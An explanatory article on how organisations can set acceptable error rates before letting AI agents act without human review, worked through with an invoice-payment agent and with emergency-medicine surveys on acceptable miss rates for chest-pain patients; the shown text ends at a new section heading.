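# Setting Acceptable Error Rates Before AI Systems Work Without Review

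## What an acceptable error rate is

An acceptable error rate, also called an error limit or tolerance, is the highest rate of a stated kind of error that the people responsible for a piece of work will accept. A manufacturer accepts some share of faulty parts, and a hospital accepts that some patients its doctors send home will turn out to be ill, because checking everything again would cost too much or take too long. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that use tools such as email, databases and payment systems to carry out tasks with several steps. While a person checks each result, most mistakes only take time to correct. Before the results can take effect unchecked, someone has to decide how many may be wrong.

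An accounts department might use an AI agent to pay 10,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order, and sends the money. Bramwell (2026), in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, reported that BILL, Visa and Billtrust had launched a similar pilot, in which AI agents pay invoices from start to finish through suppliers' websites, but only after the invoices have been approved.

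Suppose the seller of such an agent advertises it as 99% reliable. The arithmetic is simple enough:

| Error rate | Wrong payments a month | Wrong payments a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 120 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 12 |

The department still cannot tell whether to switch the agent on. It does not know what the seller counts as an error, what total the errors are divided by, how serious they are, or whether the figure covers every invoice or only those the agent paid without help.

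### What a rate has to state

Reliability engineers define reliability as the chance that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition needs an agreed meaning of failure, a known pattern of demands and a bounded set of conditions, and that AI agents so far have none of these. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. Nobody can list in advance the web pages and instructions it will meet, and its environment changes as software, data and users change.

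A supplier writes to say that its bank account has changed. The invoice agent pays into the new account without first making the confirmation call that the department's rules require. The letter turns out to be genuine, so the money goes to the right place, but the next such letter may come from a thief. Whether this payment counts as an error depends on a definition that the department has to set beforehand. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents before companies deploy them, lets the definition of an error vary by workflow, and some workflows may require a correct procedure as well as a correct result. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) counts a figure read from an invoice as wrong if the currency, period or company attached to it is wrong, even when every digit is right. A stricter definition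 gives the same agent a higher measured error rate for the same work.

An error rate also needs an exposure unit to count errors against, such as a step, a task, a patient, an hour or a mile. Lonkar separates rates per document from rates per field because they measure different things. If the agent reads ten fields on each invoice and misreads each one once in a thousand times, independently of the others, about 1% of invoices will contain at least one mistake. The seller could truthfully call this agent 99.9% reliable, counting by field, or 99% reliable, counting by invoice.

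The miss rate used in medicine can mislead in a similar way. It is the share of patients cleared by an assessment who turn out to have the condition or event. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and doctors clear 800 patients, including 8 who are ill. The miss rate is 8 in 800, or 1%, but the doctors missed 8% of the ill patients.

The acceptable rate also depends on how much harm an error does. A late payment annoys the supplier and may incur a fee, while a payment to a fraudster may never be recovered. In business email compromise, criminals use email to pose as, for example, a supplier or a manager and ask for money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts losses from this fraud in 2025 at $3 billion. Most of this fraud involved wire transfers, according to the news site CyberScoop.

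Errors with similar consequences form a severity class, and each class needs its own limit. Lonkar proposes five classes, from cosmetic slips to errors critical for safety, compliance or the law, and assigns errors to them according to how the output is used. A wrong date may matter little in a search index but a great deal when it determines a filing deadline. For the invoice agent, a limit of 1% on late payments allows 100 a month, which a department might tolerate. The same limit on payments to fraudsters would allow 100 thefts a month, and even 0.01% would allow one. With a limit of one in a million, the department would expect a theft about every eight years.

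A single percentage doesn't show these differences. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare AI systems, usually report an average score, which is the share of tasks a system completes. This score counts every task and every failure equally. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents and overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. A limit on rare or severe failures, which an average score does not reveal, is called a tail requirement.

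Finally, the rate may cover all cases or only some. Many agents pass doubtful cases to a person. A result that takes effect without human review is a released output, and the share of cases released in this way is the automation rate, or coverage. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, define the error rate among released outputs as

error rate among released outputs = wrong releases as a share of all cases ÷ automation rate

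Suppose the invoice agent pays 6,000 of the 10,000 invoices itself, sends 4,000 to a clerk, and makes 30 wrong payments. The wrong payments are 0.5% of the invoices it paid, but a seller would naturally quote the lower figure of 0.3%, which is their share of all 10,000 invoices.

The error rate for released outputs can also mislead. An agent that correctly pays only the ten easiest invoices has a perfect record but saves almost no work, so Lonkar wants accuracy on accepted cases reported together with coverage. In Cho and Sun's test on questions about financial reports, about 1.2% of released answers were wrong, but the system released only about 24% of its answers and left the rest to experts. Neither figure includes mistakes that people make on the cases they receive. Chatrath and colleagues include those mistakes by measuring the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together.

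The limit for the invoice agent might be that, of the payments it sends without review, at most one in a million may go to an account that is not the supplier's, and at most one in a hundred may arrive late.

### What changes when nobody signs off

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study of the limits software developers set on AI autonomy, uses a five-level scale to describe how much a person still does, based on who decides and who acts. The scale is adapted from the work of the human-factors researchers Endsley and Kiris.

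| Level | Division of work | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | The person decides and acts | A clerk pays every invoice |
| 2. Suggestion | AI suggests; the person decides and acts | The agent proposes an amount and account; the clerk makes the payment |
| 3. Action after sign-off | AI acts, but the result waits for approval | The agent prepares the payment; the clerk releases it |
| 4. Action subject to veto | AI decides and acts; the person may stop it | The payment goes out unless the clerk intervenes |
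| 5. Full automation | AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement | The agent pays and nobody looks |

Autonomous deployment means using a system whose results take effect without a person approving them first. It begins at level 4, where sign-off becomes optional. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) illustrates full automation with an overcrowded hospital where a model classes a patient as ineligible for emergency care and the patient is automatically barred. If a nurse must first approve or override the model's output, the hospital is at level 3.

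A clerk can stop a bad payment at both level 3 and level 4, but a veto is probably the weaker protection. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people doing a navigation task using an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. When the program failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. The most likely cause was that automation had moved them from active work to passive monitoring. The result applies to bookkeeping only by analogy, but a clerk with a veto over 10,000 payments a month has nearly 500 to watch each working day, and any payment the clerk overlooks goes out.

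Removing review changes the limit on the agent even if the department's standards stay the same. Let the department accept 10 wrong payments a month, or 0.1%, and let the clerk catch nine errors in ten. The agent may then be wrong on 1% of invoices: of its 100 errors, the clerk stops 90. Without the clerk all 100 go through, and the agent must be ten times better to give the same result. In general,

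highest error rate allowed to the agent = limit on errors that take effect ÷ share of errors that reviewers miss

Without a reviewer, the share of errors missed is 1, so the agent's own error rate must be within the limit. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

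How much stricter the limit must become depends on how good the review was. The limit must be halved if clerks caught half of the agent's errors, and cut to a tenth if they caught 90% of them. Lonkar warns against assuming that review works because it exists, since reviewers accept some wrong outputs and change some right ones. A department that has never measured how many errors its clerks catch does not know how much protection it loses by ending review.

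### Acceptable, achieved and demonstrated rates

People often confuse three questions: what error rate is acceptable, what rate the system achieves, and how sure anyone can be of the achieved rate. The acceptable rate is a decision that the people accountable for the consequences should make. The achieved rate is a fact about the system and the cases it handles, but nobody can observe it directly because it includes future cases. The demonstrated rate is the rate that the evidence so far can support.

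Cho and Sun use separate symbols for the organisation's tolerance, the true error rate among released answers, and the chance that their procedure approves a release rule that exceeds the tolerance. In their financial test, the tolerance was 5% and the error rate on fresh questions was about 1.2%. A firm that mistook the 1.2% for its tolerance would have made its standard about four times stricter without deciding to.

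The opposite confusion, assuming that a test without errors means the error rate is zero or close to it, is more dangerous. Suppose the department tries its agent on 300 invoices and finds no errors. The department needs a confidence bound, which is the highest error rate still compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence. By Lonkar's formula for a test without errors, the bound at 95% confidence is just under 1%, provided that the invoices are independent of one another. The department therefore still cannot rule out close to 100 wrong payments a month.

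An agent may also handle an invoice correctly one day and get the same invoice wrong the next. Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of the same task end the same way. Rabanser and colleagues ran each test task five times with 15 models and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another run.

Qualification tests on fresh cases whether a fixed system, with its review arrangements, meets a limit set beforehand. Chatrath and colleagues applied such a test to agents that answer audit questions about patients' records. Two of the agents were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of cases when working alone. To qualify at a target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. Chatrath and colleagues hold that an agent that is right on 80% of cases may or may not be ready, depending on whether the wrong 20% can be found and sent to a person,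 and what that costs.

Lonkar requires the limit to be set before anyone sees the test results and, once errors appear, forbids relaxing the rule for accepting outputs. Otherwise the organisation tends to accept whatever error rate the system achieves. But none of these methods determines what the limit should be. Cho and Sun start from the organisation's tolerance, Chatrath and colleagues from a specified target, and Lonkar from a maximum that the workflow's owner has chosen.

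### Where a limit can come from

An organisation can calculate an acceptable error rate by weighing the loss an error causes against the cost of the check that would catch it. It can also ask practitioners through elicitation, a set method for drawing out people's judgements or preferences. Choudhuri and colleagues, for example, studied 448 Microsoft developers, but they looked at how much autonomy the developers would allow (74% of responses stopped at sign-off or below), not how many errors they would accept. Some regulators publish numbers an organisation can use, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite. Finally, an organisation can study records of incidents and human error to learn what people already tolerate, although a total such as IC3's $3 billion can't be turned into a rate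 without a count of the payments that went to the right place.

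## Working out the rate from what errors and checks cost

A department can calculate the error rate below which checks cost more than they save. It needs to know the cost of reviewing one case (r), the loss from one uncaught error (L), and the share of errors that a reviewer catches (q).

If the agent gets a share e of cases wrong and nobody reviews them, the expected loss per case is eL. With review, the department pays r for every case and still loses (1 − q)eL to the errors that the reviewer misses. Skipping review is cheaper as long as

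eL < r + (1 − q)eL, which simplifies to e < r ÷ (qL)

Suppose a clerk's check costs $4 per invoice, a wrong payment costs $2,000 on average, and the clerk catches 80% of wrong payments. The limit on the agent's error rate is then 4 ÷ (0.8 × 2,000), or 0.25%. At that rate, 10,000 invoices include 25 wrong payments. Checking them all costs $40,000 and catches 20 of the errors, which saves $40,000. If the agent's error rate is below 0.25%, checking costs more than it saves.

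Lonkar derives an equivalent rule, using the error rate that remains after review, which can include errors that reviewers introduce. Engineers have used similar reasoning for decades. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyses Chow's rule of 1970, under which a program that sorts items into classes should withhold its answer when the chance of error is too high relative to the cost of withholding. If withholding costs a fifth as much as a mistake, the program should answer only when it is at least 80% sure.

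Chow's rule applies to each case separately, and an average error rate can hide cases that need a check. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 invoices carry new bank details, and the agent gets 10 of those wrong but only 5 of the other 9,500. Its overall error rate of 0.15% is within the limit, yet checking just the 500 would cost $2,000 and save $16,000. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that when reviewers can take only a fixed number of cases, the cheapest policy is to send them the cases with the largest expected saving, after counting the reviewers' own errors.

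One check can catch several kinds of error, so the department has to add up e × q × L over all the severity classes and compare the total with r. The formula gives a limit of 10% for a late payment costing $50 and 0.01% for a payment to a fraudster costing $50,000. An agent exactly at both limits should still have a reviewer, since each $4 check would prevent $4 of expected loss from lateness and another $4 from fraud.

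The result is only as accurate as the three numbers used to calculate it. If L is between $500 and $10,000 and q is between 50% and 90%, the limit for the invoice agent could be anywhere from 0.04% to 1.6%. The share of errors that reviewers catch is easy to overlook. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI-assisted checks on payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. By reviewing flagged cases alone, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target when reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, and 21 reached it when reviewers corrected all of them. Failed corrections still took up reviewers' time.

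Trusting an agent too much also tends to do more harm than trusting it too little. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how long to check each AI draft. Finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600. Checking is then no longer worth the time once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. If drafts are wrong much more often than that, but the worker believes the error rate is a tenth of what it is, the worker saves about 12 minutes per task by checking less but ends up 33.5 minutes worse off overall because of the extra errors. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. A department unsure of its numbers should therefore lean towards the stricter limit.

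### Replacing a person

Review costs little when a clerk only has to compare a few fields with a document, but much more when the reviewer has to think the whole case through again. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that if people check everything a tool produces, the tool is still worth its cost for extracting fields but not for work that depends heavily on judgement. For that kind of work, firms may realistically have to choose between letting an agent work alone and having a person do the job.

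Let the person make errors at a rate h, and let the agent save s per case. The agent is cheaper overall if its extra errors cost less than it saves:

(e − h)L < s, or e < h + s ÷ L

Suppose clerks who pay invoices themselves get 0.2% wrong, and the agent saves $5 per invoice. With L still at $2,000, that saving covers an extra error rate of $5 / $2,000, or 0.25%, so the agent may get up to 0.45% wrong. On 10,000 invoices a month, the department would accept 45 wrong payments instead of the clerks' 20, because the 25 extra errors cost $50,000 and the agent saves $50,000. Lijo solves the same equation for the time lost to an error. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using if each error wastes less than 600 minutes.

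There are good reasons to reject this trade-off. The department keeps the savings, while suppliers wait for payments that were sent elsewhere. A professional's duty of care doesn't normally weaken because the work gets cheaper, and patients might object strongly to a hospital that doubled its mistakes to save on salaries. Someone who rejects the trade-off would require e ≤ h, so that the agent makes no more errors than the person it replaces.

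That rule can be expensive. An agent with an error rate of 0.21% would make one more wrong payment a month than the clerks. That payment would cost $2,000, but the department would have to give up $50,000 to avoid it. Organisations also accept more errors from people to save money, for example by giving clerks less time per invoice. The disagreement is partly about whether the people who suffer the errors share in the saving. If suppliers got faster payment and full compensation for mistakes, the case for a strict human benchmark would be weaker, though compensation doesn't resolve the disagreement over errors that nobody can undo.

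### Thresholds in medicine

Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H the harm of treating someone who does not. If the probability of disease is p, *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains, treatment is worthwhile when pB exceeds (1 − p)H. The treatment threshold is therefore

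treatment threshold = H ÷ (H + B)

If B is nine times H, doctors should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%.

A test adds a third option. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two further thresholds. Below the testing threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. A test helps only between the two, where its result can change the decision. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas for a harmless test. Adding a term T for the harm of the test itself gives

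testing threshold = [(1 − specificity) × H + T] ÷ [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. If both are 90% and B is again nine times H, a harmless test has a testing threshold of 1.2% and a test-treatment threshold of 50%. If the test does a tenth as much harm as needless treatment, the testing threshold doubles to 2.4%. For a test that never gives a false alarm, the formula reduces to T ÷ (sensitivity × B), which has the same form as the invoice department's r ÷ (qL).

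Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, applied Pauker and Kassirer's method to patients with a suspected acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. They calculated a testing threshold of 2.0%, below which a patient would not benefit from further tests. Mark, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation and Comparative Analysis of Coronary Risk Stratification Strategies*, report that the same equation gave a threshold of 0.7% to 0.9% when they updated the estimates of risks, benefits and test performance. These figures are below the 1% to 2% miss rate that clinical guidelines accept for these patients.

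Vickers and Elkin built on this idea in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They treated the probability at which a patient would opt for treatment as a statement of how that patient weighs missed disease against needless treatment. A threshold of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so it implies that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The net benefit of a way of selecting patients is then

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × odds at the threshold) ÷ number of patients

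Mark and colleagues followed 13,192 emergency patients with chest pain. Within 60 days, 492 of them died, had a serious cardiac event, or had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The table compares sending everyone for further tests with two ways of choosing whom to send: RISTRA-ACS, the researchers' risk calculator, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The table gives net benefit as a number of patients, without dividing by the total of 13,192.

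| Who goes for further tests | With an event | Without an event | Net benefit at a 1% threshold | Net benefit at a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 492 | 12,700 | 364 | 233 |
| Those RISTRA-ACS does not class as very low risk | 480 | 7,268 | 407 | 332 |
| Those with measurable troponin | 396 | 1,110 | 385 | 373 |

Testing everyone misses nobody but has the lowest net benefit at both thresholds. At the 1% threshold, its 12,700 false alarms count as much as 128 missed events. The troponin rule has the highest net benefit at the 2% threshold, although it misses 96 patients. Mark and colleagues found that testing everyone was the best strategy only at thresholds below 0.3%.

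These false alarms cause harm. Several studies that Mark and colleagues cite found that further cardiac testing led to more procedures on patients' arteries without a notable fall in other serious events soon afterwards, although long-term studies found small reductions in heart attacks and deaths. The initial assessment can also do harm. To account for this, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest asking how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 500, the doctor subtracts 1/500 from the net benefit. For RISTRA-ACS at the 1% threshold, this lowers the net benefit by 26 patients to 381, still more than the 364 for testing everyone.

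### From a whole task to its steps

A limit on wrong payments applies to the whole task, but the agent may take 20 steps to pay an invoice. If every step has to succeed and errors are independent, the task's success rate is the success rate per step raised to the 20th power. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the task succeeds only 82% of the time. To complete 99% of tasks correctly, each step needs a success rate of 0.99^(1/20), or about 99.95%. For small error rates, the limit per step is roughly the limit for the task divided by the number of steps.

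If later checks catch and repair 80% of the agent's mistakes, it can make five times as many, so the limit per step rises from 0.05% to 0.25%. It is less certain that agents can do this unaided. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) cite one study in which models failed to improve their reasoning by reviewing it themselves, and another in which outside feedback helped models repair code. Comparing the agent's work with the purchase order is therefore probably a safer basis for a looser limit than telling the agent to check its own work.

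Errors may also depend on one another. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing output can then lead it to a second wrong diagnosis. Yan and colleagues examined 950 agent runs on a benchmark and 163 recorded coding sessions. In both sets, they predicted later errors better with models that included earlier errors than with models that ignored them. They call the analysis exploratory, and the error labels for the coding sessions are provisional. They also cite an experiment in which inserting mistakes into a model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate, except in the tested versions that reason at length before answering.

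Because errors in different steps can be related, a calculation that treats them as independent can be wrong in either direction. If a department tests each step separately with correct inputs, it will miss the errors that earlier errors cause, and whole tasks will fail more often than calculated. But if it measures steps during real runs, where errors cluster, fewer tasks will fail than calculated. In the extreme case, where all 20 steps fail together or not at all, a 1% error rate per step means that 1% of tasks fail, not the calculated 18%. A department can avoid this problem by measuring how often complete tasks fail.

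### Losses too large to average

Errors in different tasks can also share a cause. Suppose two invoice agents both get 0.25% of payments wrong. One makes about 25 scattered mistakes every month, which cost the department about $50,000. The other makes none for 39 months, and then a software fault sends 1,000 payments to the wrong accounts in a single month, at a cost of $2 million. Both lose $50,000 a month on average, so the break-even formula gives the same result for both. A company with $1.5 million in reserves would survive the scattered mistakes, but the bad month would bankrupt it before it could collect the savings from later months.

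Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) measures this difference. It is the average loss in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of months. For the agent with scattered mistakes, that average is roughly $70,000. The agent with the rare fault loses $2 million in one month out of 40 and nothing in the rest, so its worst 5% of months average $1 million. A company could require the CVaR to stay below, say, $200,000. Limiting only the loss that the company stays within in 95% of months would not guard against the rare fault, because the second agent loses nothing in 97.5% of months. Chatrath and colleagues likewise include a risk constraint in READY.

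CVaR limits the size of bad outcomes, while a cap on severe events limits how often those events happen, however much the agent saves. Lonkar combines such caps with expected cost. The organisation rules out any way of dividing cases between the system and its reviewers that lets a critical kind of error exceed its own maximum, however good the other results, and chooses the option with the lowest expected cost from the rest.

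Owners can set a cap on ruinous errors from the chance of ruin they will accept. If one bad payment could destroy the company, and they accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of that per year, an agent that pays 120,000 invoices a year may make such an error at most once in 120 million payments. No realistic trial could demonstrate a rate that low, and it is easier to make the ruinous error impossible. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes a travel agent program that may rebook a domestic flight by itself only if the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. The invoice department could similarly send large payments to a clerk. It would also need to limit the agent's total payments per day, since many small mistakes could together ruin the company.

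### Losses that fall on others, and harms without a price

The formulas give a sensible answer for society only if L includes everyone's losses. In Lijo's model, an error that escapes takes up time later, often someone else's. Suppose that $500 of the $2,000 loss from a wrong payment falls on the department and $1,500 on the supplier. A department that counts only its own loss will calculate a limit of 1% instead of 0.25%. At an error rate of 1%, ending review saves the department $40,000 a month in checks and costs it $40,000 in errors the clerk would have caught. Those errors cost suppliers another $120,000.

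Making the department compensate its suppliers would make its own calculation match the total. This works for money that someone can trace and repay, but it works less well when victims never learn what went wrong, as when a program wrongly rejects a job applicant. Even if the total is correct and the gains exceed the losses, it may still be unfair for one group to gain while another loses.

Some harms, such as a death or a wrongful arrest, are hard to price, but any limit on how often they may happen implies a price, even if nobody states it. Suppose the invoice department will end review only when no more than one payment in a million goes to the wrong account. If a check costs $4 and catches 80% of errors, that limit makes sense only if the department values avoiding each such error at $5 million, since 4 ÷ (0.8 × 0.000001) = 5,000,000. Either the department cares about something besides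 the money, such as its suppliers' trust, or its limit is too strict. Health services make similar calculations with lives. Mark and colleagues estimated that scanning the heart arteries of chest-pain patients at a 0.7% risk threshold costs $150,000 for each year of healthy life gained.

People who do the work may still reject the calculated figure. In the tuberculosis studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, calculations put the treatment threshold at around 2% to 3%, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20% to 50%. One possible reason is that doctors feel worse about a death from their treatment than about one from the untreated disease. Among 28 health workers in Rwanda, including regret and cost in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% they gave by intuition. Among 242 health workers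 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, including both lowered the calculated threshold slightly, from 2.9% to 2.0%, while the intuitive figure was 25%.

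## Surveys that ask practitioners for an error rate

An organisation can ask the people who do the work what error rate they would accept, instead of calculating a limit. Researchers have put this question to emergency doctors several times, usually about patients with chest pain. These patients made more than 6.5 million visits to US emergency departments in 2017, and most of them did not have a heart problem. Hospitals cannot admit everyone, so doctors send home the patients whose tests look reassuring, knowing that a few will have a heart attack or die within weeks. In the surveys, doctors give the highest rate of these outcomes that they would accept.

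### Chest-pain patients sent home

In an early survey in Boston, John Nagurney's team interviewed 31 emergency doctors at two Harvard-affiliated hospitals, according to MDedge's *Discharge Error Rate for Chest Pain*. The team did this because medical papers had begun to describe 1% as an acceptable rate of wrongly sending chest-pain patients home, without evidence that doctors agreed. Sixteen doctors (52%) considered 1% to 2% acceptable, and another eight (26%) said 1% to 5%. The team interviewed many of the doctors again a few weeks later and averaged the two answers if they differed.

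Doctors at Christchurch Hospital in New Zealand gave a similar answer. Flaws (2009) reports in *Validation of the Shared Decision-Making Model* that they thought a risk of 2% or more was too high to send a patient home. Pauker and Kassirer's equation also gave 2% for that hospital. The researchers also tried to survey people without medical training, but too few managed to complete the form.

Later surveys used a question from *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event* (Than, Herbert and colleagues, 2013). Respondents imagine a fit person of about 50 to 60. They choose one of eight rates, from 0.01% to 5%, as the acceptable level of "possibly missed" major cardiac events within 30 days when a doctor stops investigating and sends a patient home. These events usually include deaths, heart attacks and procedures to restore blood flow to the heart.

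Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues asked this question at a 2018 emergency medicine conference in Las Vegas and reported the answers in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home* (2021). Of 1,391 attendees, 509 completed the survey through the conference app. About two-thirds of respondents were senior physicians, and the rest were mostly doctors in training, physician assistants and nurses. The last column of the table counts everyone who chose the rate shown or a higher one, because someone who accepts a rate of 1% would presumably accept any lower rate too.

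| Rate of missed events | Chose this rate | Would accept this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 72 (14%) | 509 (100%) |
| 0.1% | 169 (33%) | 437 (86%) |
| 0.25% | 51 (10%) | 268 (53%) |
| 0.5% | 67 (13%) | 217 (43%) |
| 1% | 118 (23%) | 150 (29%) |
| 2% | 30 (6%) | 32 (6%) |
| 4% | 2 (under 1%) | 2 (under 1%) |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |

Nearly half of respondents (47%) would accept an error rate of no more than 0.1%, and the highest answer was 400 times the lowest. A hospital that wanted a single limit from this survey would have to decide how to combine the answers, since the most common answer is 0.1%, the median is 0.25% and the average is about 0.5%.

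Later in 2018, the American College of Emergency Physicians published a guideline stating that most patients and doctors would accept a miss rate of 1% to 2%. The conference survey does not support this claim about doctors, since only 29% of respondents would accept 1% and only 6% would accept 2%. According to ACEP Now's *How to Manage Suspected Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2018), the guideline committee knew that most emergency physicians aim to miss fewer than 1%, but it chose its figure partly because it doubted that further tests do more good than harm once the risk is down to 2%. Researchers have used the same argument to calculate testing thresholds.

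A physician named Jerry Jones argued in a comment on the article that emergency doctors should aim for a miss rate of zero, because those who aim for 2% will miss more than 2%. Jones also asked whether doctors were working for the patient or for an insurance company. But a doctor who aims to miss nobody still needs to know when to stop testing.

The guideline does not seem to have changed many practitioners' views. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, repeated the survey at the same conference in 2021. Half of the 126 respondents would accept a miss rate of no more than 0.1%, and 31% chose 1% or 2%, almost the same shares as before. The comparison is rough because the 2021 conference was online, few of its 2,187 attendees answered, and a much smaller share of respondents worked in the United States.

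### What the answers measure

Grock, Celedon and Hsiao (2021), in *Counterpoint*, argued that the word "missed" had led doctors to give lower answers. It implies that the doctor is at fault, and few doctors would admit to being comfortable with missing a dangerous illness. Samuels and colleagues, who include most of the researchers behind the 2018 survey, reused the wording but conceded that "missed" may suggest poor practice and lawsuits.

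Grock and colleagues also doubted that doctors act on the limits they state. The American Heart Association had recommended years earlier that doctors send low-risk patients home after reassuring tests, so the critics found it hard to believe that respondents were still admitting patients with a 0.1% risk.

There is some evidence that doctors admit patients they could send home under a looser limit. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study in a New York emergency department that questioned doctors just after they had decided to admit a patient with a suspected acute coronary syndrome. The study covered 259 patients, and Weinstock and colleagues report that the doctors would not have admitted 29% of them if a miss rate of 1% to 2% had been acceptable. The doctors were judging real patients, so this result is probably better evidence about practice than the conference survey, although their answers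 were still hypothetical.

The third criticism concerns what counts as a major cardiac event. A patient who goes home, sees a cardiologist and has a planned procedure to widen an artery counts as a missed event, even if the delay did no harm. Samuels and colleagues cite a study in which 58% of the events were procedures of this kind. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, 2.2% of 926 patients whom doctors sent home had an event under a broad definition. When the researchers counted only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures, the rate fell to 0.5%. A hospital with a limit of 1% would exceed it under the first definition and meet it under the second.

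Respondents may also have had different totals in mind. Doctors often quote a 2% rate of missed heart attacks, from a study that found 19 of them among 10,689 patients. The 2% is the share of heart-attack patients whom doctors sent home. Weinstock and colleagues point out that the missed cases were only 0.17% of all the patients in the study. A doctor who believes that 2% of the patients sent home have a missed heart attack may think a 1% limit would halve the number of misses, but it could allow several times as many as the study found.

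The answers a survey offers probably also affect the rate people choose. *Non-ED Providers Have Surprisingly Low Risk Tolerance* (2019) describes a survey by Chin and colleagues that asked how often it would be acceptable to miss a dangerous illness in a family member. The article lists five possible answers: 10%, 5%, 1%, 0.1% and less than a millionth of 1%. Emergency staff chose 1% for nearly all the illnesses, other doctors chose 0.1%, and patients and their families chose the lowest rate. Anyone who wanted a limit stricter than 0.1% had to choose practically zero. Emergency staff at the Las Vegas conference could choose 0.25% or 0.5%, and about a quarter of them did. The surveys also differed in other ways, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in results came from the options.

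These results also conflict with studies cited by Grock and colleagues, in which patients seemed less cautious than doctors after discussing the decision with them. One likely reason is that those patients had heard about the drawbacks of staying in hospital, whereas Chin's question apparently asked only about the missed illness and so gave people little reason to accept any errors.

### Limits that current practice does not meet

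Many respondents asked for lower miss rates than hospitals achieve. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* tested four risk scores and found that between 0.7% and 1.5% of the patients they classed as low risk had a major cardiac event within 30 days. *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management* reported a lower rate, 0.20%, over 12,853 visits that ended with the patient going home after a short observation. The median respondent in Las Vegas would accept that rate, but the 47% who wanted 0.1% or less would not.

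The strictest answer, 0.01%, may be unachievable even for patients who stay in hospital. Weinstock and colleagues cite a study of 7,266 patients whom doctors admitted despite reassuring heart tracings, vital signs and blood tests. Four of them, about 0.06%, had a life-threatening event during their stay.

Admitting more patients to meet a strict limit also puts those patients at risk. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that preventable harm in hospital contributes to the death of one in 164 patients admitted, or 0.6%. The risk to a fit 50-year-old is probably much smaller, since many hospital patients are old or very ill, but even a risk far below 0.6% could outweigh a 0.01% risk of a missed event.

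A survey can show this conflict by asking about both kinds of error. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, surveyed a random sample of Dutch family doctors and received 313 complete answers. For patients without typical symptoms, about 70% of the doctors set the highest acceptable risk of missing an acute coronary syndrome between 0.1% and 1%. The survey also asked how many unnecessary hospital referrals were acceptable for each real case, and 75% set the maximum at 50 or fewer.

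Harskamp and colleagues concluded that doctors relying on their own judgement could not meet both of the limits the respondents wanted. To miss fewer than 1% of cases, they would have to refer virtually every patient. If they made only 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals per case, they would miss 1% to 5%. Meeting both limits would require better tests, which most respondents said they would welcome.

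*National survey of emergency physicians on the risk stratification* asked Canadian doctors about tears and similar emergencies in the aorta. Almost all (99.6%) accepted that they would miss some cases, and two-thirds wanted the miss rate to be below 1%.

### What people accept from AI

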